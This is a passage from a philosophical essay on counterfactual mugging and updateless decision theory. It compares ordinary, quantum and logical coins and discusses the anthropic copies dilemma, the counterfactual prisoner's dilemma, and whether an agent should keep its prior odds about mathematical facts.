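A reader of Nesov's post suggested a more familiar version. A company has two lottery tickets left, one of which wins $10,000. You are away, so a friend buys one for you for $100. It loses, and he asks for his money back. Another reader thought you would owe him the $100, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But repaying a friend also protects the friendship, and there is no sign in the story that he would have kept the prize from someone unwilling to repay him.

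The advance calculation also depends on which predictors the agent might have met. One reader imagined No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega. If the agent had a probability *p* of meeting No-mega and otherwise met Omega, paying would be the better policy only if 4,950 × (1 − *p*) exceeded 10,000 × *p*, or *p* < 0.33. An updateless agent can't dismiss No-mega just because Omega appeared. She can answer that she had no more reason to expect No-mega than a being who rewards people for paying, so the two cancel out.

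### An ordinary coin, a quantum coin and a logical coin

Nesov adds in a postscript that the coin lands the same way in nearly all the branch weight, which rules out the possibility that many of the agent's successors received the $10,000. With a quantum coin, that would be possible again. A logical coin rules it out more firmly, because the result depends on an unknown mathematical fact. For example, Omega might look up the 10,000th digit of pi and count an odd digit as heads, and if the digit is even, it could not have been odd.

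| Coin | Who gets the $10,000 | "You" as the instance who sees tails | "You" as the decision procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nobody, though the agent might have | Paying helps nobody | Pay, if she keeps the odds from before the toss |
| Quantum | Her successor in the heads branch | Paying helps someone else | Pay, if she values that successor's money |
| Logical | Nobody, and nobody could have | Paying helps nobody | Pay, if she keeps the odds from before she knew the digit |

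With an ordinary coin, an agent who identifies with her decision procedure must also be updateless to justify paying, because once she takes into account that the coin landed tails, nothing her procedure returns can benefit anyone in her world. With a quantum coin, she can accept that she is in the tails branch and still count the $10,000 as a result of what her procedure returns, because Omega actually made a forecast in the heads branch and acted on it. This helps to explain why Drescher thinks paying is easier to justify with a quantum coin.

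An agent who identifies with one instance may have a different reason to pay if Omega forecasts by simulation. On tails, Omega asks the original for $100. On heads, it tells a simulation of her that the coin landed tails and sees whether the simulation pays. Exactly one instance hears the request in each case, so she can give equal credence to being the original and being the simulation. If she wants the original to have the money, paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100, which is again $4,950. She loses this reason if she knows that Omega reasoned about her without simulating her.

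### Whether paying is a gift or a plan

Suppose the coin is a quantum coin and Omega ran no simulation. On one view, which fits Soares's usage in *Notes on Can you control the past*, the person in the heads branch is now someone else. Paying is then a gift that costs the agent $100 and brings the other person $10,000, but a selfish agent has no reason to make it. A generous causal reasoner has no reason to pay either, because nothing she does in her branch causes Omega to pay in the other.

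This view is compatible with the Deutsch–Wallace rule of weighing successors' rewards by branch weight. Under the rule, she should commit to paying before the toss. But the successor whom Omega asks for $100 has already split from the other one, and the rule applies only to branches that will develop from her own. She can therefore always follow the rule and still refuse to pay.

Refusing to pay does conflict with Wallace's assumption that an agent's plans agree with her later selves' preferences. The assumption is easy to accept when each successor's acts affect only her own branch. In the mugging, the earlier agent wants her tails successor to pay, but a tails successor who cares only about her own branch wants to keep the money.

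Price (2008) discusses such a change of interests in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*. He imagines a man who is dividing benefits among children and learns that he will be reincarnated as one of them. If that child will care only about himself, the man has no reason to start favouring him now. Price says that the reincarnation would not be survival "in any sense that matters here". By that standard, a tails successor who refuses is no longer the earlier agent in the relevant sense, but she can accept this and still keep the $100.

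On another view, paying is ordinary planning, because the successor who pays is carrying out her part of a shared policy that the agent would have chosen for both successors. But sharing a procedure explains only how her choice can affect the other branch, not why she should value what happens there. The selfish twins in the Prisoner's Dilemma could cooperate because each gained. Here one successor pays and the other gains, so the view also requires the agent's concern for both successors to continue after the split.

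On a third view, it makes no difference whether the heads branch is real. An updateless agent gives heads and tails a weight of ½ each and calculates an expected gain of $4,950, whether she is averaging over two successors or two possibilities. She would pay with any of the three coins, as long as her initial odds were the same.

### Copies in green and red rooms

Yudkowsky's updateless dilemma tests these views. An experimenter looks at a binary digit of pi that the agent doesn't know. If it is 1, 18 copies of her wake in green rooms and two in red rooms. If it is 0, two wake in green rooms and 18 in red. The experimenter then offers the copies in green rooms a deal. If they all accept, each copy in a green room gets $1 and each copy in a red room loses $3. The agent cares equally about all her copies, so selfishness can't explain a refusal.

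In advance, a policy of accepting is worth

*½ × (18 × 1 − 2 × 3) + ½ × (2 × 1 − 18 × 3) = ½ × 12 − ½ × 52 = −$20.*

An agent who wakes in a green room may reason that she is nine times as likely to see green on heads as on tails, so her credence in heads should be 90%. Accepting then seems to be worth

*0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 52 = $5.60.*

She therefore accepts a deal that she wanted all her copies to refuse. Yudkowsky concluded that agents who update on such evidence would want to change themselves to stop doing so. He found the same conflict in an agent that cares only about the number of paperclips in the world, so the conflict doesn't depend on how the copies value one another.

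The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to him that each copy should claim only a share of the responsibility for the group's decision. On heads, 18 copies make the decision together, and on tails only two do. The calculation becomes

*0.9 × 12/18 − 0.1 × 52/2 = −$2,*

so she refuses. There are ten copies in green rooms on average, and 10 × −$2 is the original −$20. Yudkowsky's first reaction was distaste, but the suggestion identifies the error in the $5.60. The agent counted the whole group's result as the effect of her answer, and she also gave heads extra weight because more copies would be answering. An agent who thinks of herself as the procedure can give her choice full credit for the result, but she then has to use the odds from before she woke.

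If each copy in a green room instead had a separate bet that won $1 on heads and lost $3 on tails, the conflict would disappear. The policy of accepting would be worth ½ × 18 − ½ × 6 = $6 in advance, and each copy who updated would expect to gain $0.60. A reader also showed that the original conflict doesn't require copies. It arises when twenty different people draw marbles from a bucket that holds either 18 green and two red or two green and 18 red, and those who draw green are offered the original deal.

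*Outlawing anthropics dissolving the dilemma* separates an agent who cares about all her copies from one who cares about a particular body and its continuation. Suppose the second kind of agent is equally likely to wake in any of the 20 rooms. Before the experiment, she expects the deal to cost her $1 on average. Once she sees a green room, she knows she will gain $1 from it. She changes her mind because she has learned that she is one of the winners.

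Yudkowsky specified that the coin was not quantum and that the choice of digit was not random. One reader inferred that he wanted the many-worlds interpretation to be irrelevant. With a quantum coin, both results would occur, leaving 40 successors. An agent who cared about all 40 would refuse the deal whatever room she woke in, because the large losses in the tails branch would be real. With a logical coin, only one group of 20 exists. If the digit is 1, the 18 losers in red rooms are impossible, so concern for people in other branches cannot be her reason for refusing.

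She could avoid the conflict by denying that a green room is evidence about the digit. Yudkowsky had explained the day before, in *Forcing Anthropics*, why he couldn't simply do this. In a large enough universe, random collisions of particles would occasionally form brains, called Boltzmann brains, with every possible experience. Almost all of these experiences would be chaotic, but a few would be as orderly as ours. If an agent ignores how rare her experience would be among observers like her, she loses a natural reason for rejecting the theory that she is a Boltzmann brain. A reader replied that Boltzmann brains can't benefit from good reasoning, so an agent should choose for the sake of those who can, but this doesn't settle what she should believe.

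### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

Chris Leong and another writer independently proposed a version of the mugging in which the agent who pays also gains. Omega tosses a coin and asks the agent for $100 whichever way it lands. Omega then gives her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Value in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
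| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the agent treats what she would have done on the other coin result as fixed, refusing to pay always saves her $100. But an agent who reasons this way on both results gets nothing, while one who always pays gets $9,900 however the coin lands. Supporters of updateless choice conclude that an agent should also consider situations that are inconsistent with what she has seen.

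One critic objected that paying here requires no concern for anyone in the other situation. If the agent's responses to heads and tails come from the same reasoning, then by paying she ensures that she would have paid on the other result, and Omega rewards *her*. She is like one of a pair of twins in rooms of different colours. She could therefore pay in this case and still refuse in the original mugging, where only the agent who saw heads would benefit.

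A defender accepted the point and suggested asking for $200 on tails and $100 on heads, so that the agent couldn't assume she would respond the same way to both. The change helps only if the difference in price might affect her decision. Someone who only compares each price with $10,000 is still doing the same calculation twice. If her decisions are independent, she needs to choose a whole policy to get the $9,900. She can still choose it out of self-interest, because it leaves her better off than never paying, whichever way the coin lands.

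### Whether the distribution of gains matters

With a quantum coin, the original mugging makes one real person poorer and another richer. The average of $4,950 ignores how the money is distributed between them. Price argues that an agent who believes in many worlds may reasonably care about that distribution. Decision theory allows preferences about anything real, and all the branches are real under the many-worlds interpretation. Wallace's theorem excludes preferences about the whole distribution by assuming that an agent values only things within individual branches.

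Price illustrates the objection with a swimmer who loses his right leg to a shark. Surgeons offer to make a mirror-image copy of him and give him the copy's one good leg, so that he will wake with two legs and his copy with none. Price would be much less willing to accept this than an ordinary operation with a small risk of losing both legs. Learning that the copy would wake in a branch of very low weight would not reassure Price. We can discount an unlikely victim in a single world because he will probably never exist, but in a branching world he certainly exists, and his pain is real even if his branch has very little weight.

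Hilary Greaves, who defends a version of the Deutsch–Wallace rule, treats branch weight as a measure of how much an agent should care about each branch. According to Price, she replies that the analogy with fairness fails because fairness concerns different people, whereas all the successors in a branching world are "me". Price answers that decision theory depends on what the agent cares about when she chooses, and she can care about people whether or not she will become them. Greaves's reply would help less after the toss, because the successor who saw tails will not become the one who saw heads.

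Defenders of the rule also argue that there is no workable alternative, since an agent can't give equal shares to branches that have no definite number. Price replies that the agent can refuse to let any successor fall below a certain level, which doesn't require counting branches. Defenders can also appeal to the plausibility of the axioms. Price answers with the example of a parent who could leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. The second will makes nobody worse off, but many people would reject it as unfair.

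Price's objection doesn't necessarily favour refusing Omega. He suggests someone might accept small sacrifices in most branches to ensure that one successor wins a large prize, and such a person could gladly pay $100. But suppose Omega wanted her hand instead, and she wouldn't let any successor lose a hand for another's gain. She would refuse if the coin were quantum, however large the prize. She might accept the same terms with an ordinary coin, since she could hope that nobody would lose a hand. For her, it matters whether the other branch is real, even though she chooses her policy in advance. Only an updateless agent who ranks policies by their weighted average can ignore this.

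### Staying updateless about mathematics

A logical coin raises a further problem because the agent may be able to work out the result. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) discusses a case from Dai in which the mugging depends on the millionth digit of pi. The agent must choose a decision procedure before she can calculate the digit, but she can calculate it by the time Omega asks for the money. The question is whether she should still pay once she has a proof that the digit is even.

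The argument for paying starts with an AI that has to write another program to face Omega. The program will be able to calculate the digit, but the AI can't, and the AI will receive the winnings or bear the loss. Its only relevant decision is whether the program should pay when the digit is even. This amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the AI thinks both equally likely, it should accept, so it should write a program that pays even when it can prove the digit is even. To the program, this is like paying because 2 + 2 might not have been 4. By the same reasoning, an agent that wants to act as it would have programmed a successor to act must keep its original odds about mathematics forever.

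One reader objected that Omega's forecast makes no sense here. If the digit is odd, Omega has to predict what the agent would have done after verifying that it was even, but an agent who checked correctly would have found that it was odd. Omega could deceive a simulated agent by making her calculations go wrong, but then an agent who had just proved that the digit was even would have to wonder whether her own calculations had gone wrong too.

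Another reader proposed that Omega compare two proofs, one that the agent pays if the digit is even and one that she refuses if it is even. When the digit is odd, both statements are provable, because anything follows from a falsehood, so Omega should go by the shorter proof. But if there were a very short proof that the digit was odd, the agent might be unable to make the proof that she pays shorter than the other. A possible answer is that a mathematical fact can stand in for a coin flip only if it is harder to establish than simple facts about the agent. If the fact were easy to establish, she would have known it in advance and would never have committed herself to paying.

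A deeper objection is that learning mathematics differs from learning one's location. An updateless agent starts with a fixed collection of possible worlds. When she makes an ordinary observation, she learns only which of them she is in. But she can learn from a proof that some of those worlds were never possible, which changes the value of the whole policy. The reader who raised this objection thought the agent should refuse to pay in Dai's case. Another reader saw no difference in principle, and described a safe whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. Not knowing the answer then feels just like not knowing what is in the safe. The two kinds of ignorance can closely resemble each other, as this example shows, but only the contents of the safe could have been different.

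The odds are also less secure than those of a quantum coin. Omega can't choose how a quantum coin lands, but it might have picked a digit it already knew to be even. Even if its choice was fair, the agent has to decide how much of its mathematical knowledge to ignore. Suppose Omega uses the first digit of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, asks for $10 if it is even, and pays $9 if it is odd and the agent would have paid had it been even. If the agent treats odd and even as equally likely, a policy of paying loses 50 cents on average. But the first digits of large numbers like this tend to be small, and a standard rule for their frequencies makes an odd digit about 61% likely, in which case the policy gains about $1.57 on average. The digit is actually 2, so an agent who started out knowing this would expect to lose $10. Branch weights physically fix the odds of a quantum coin, but nothing comparable determines which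 of these states of knowledge an updateless agent should start from.

One participant in the discussion thought that an AI should very likely be written to keep the original odds. But Dai was asking which decision theory he himself should follow, which the participant considered much harder. The AI that writes the program doesn't know the digit and may collect $10,000, whereas an agent who has calculated that the digit is even knows that neither she nor anyone else could ever collect the money.
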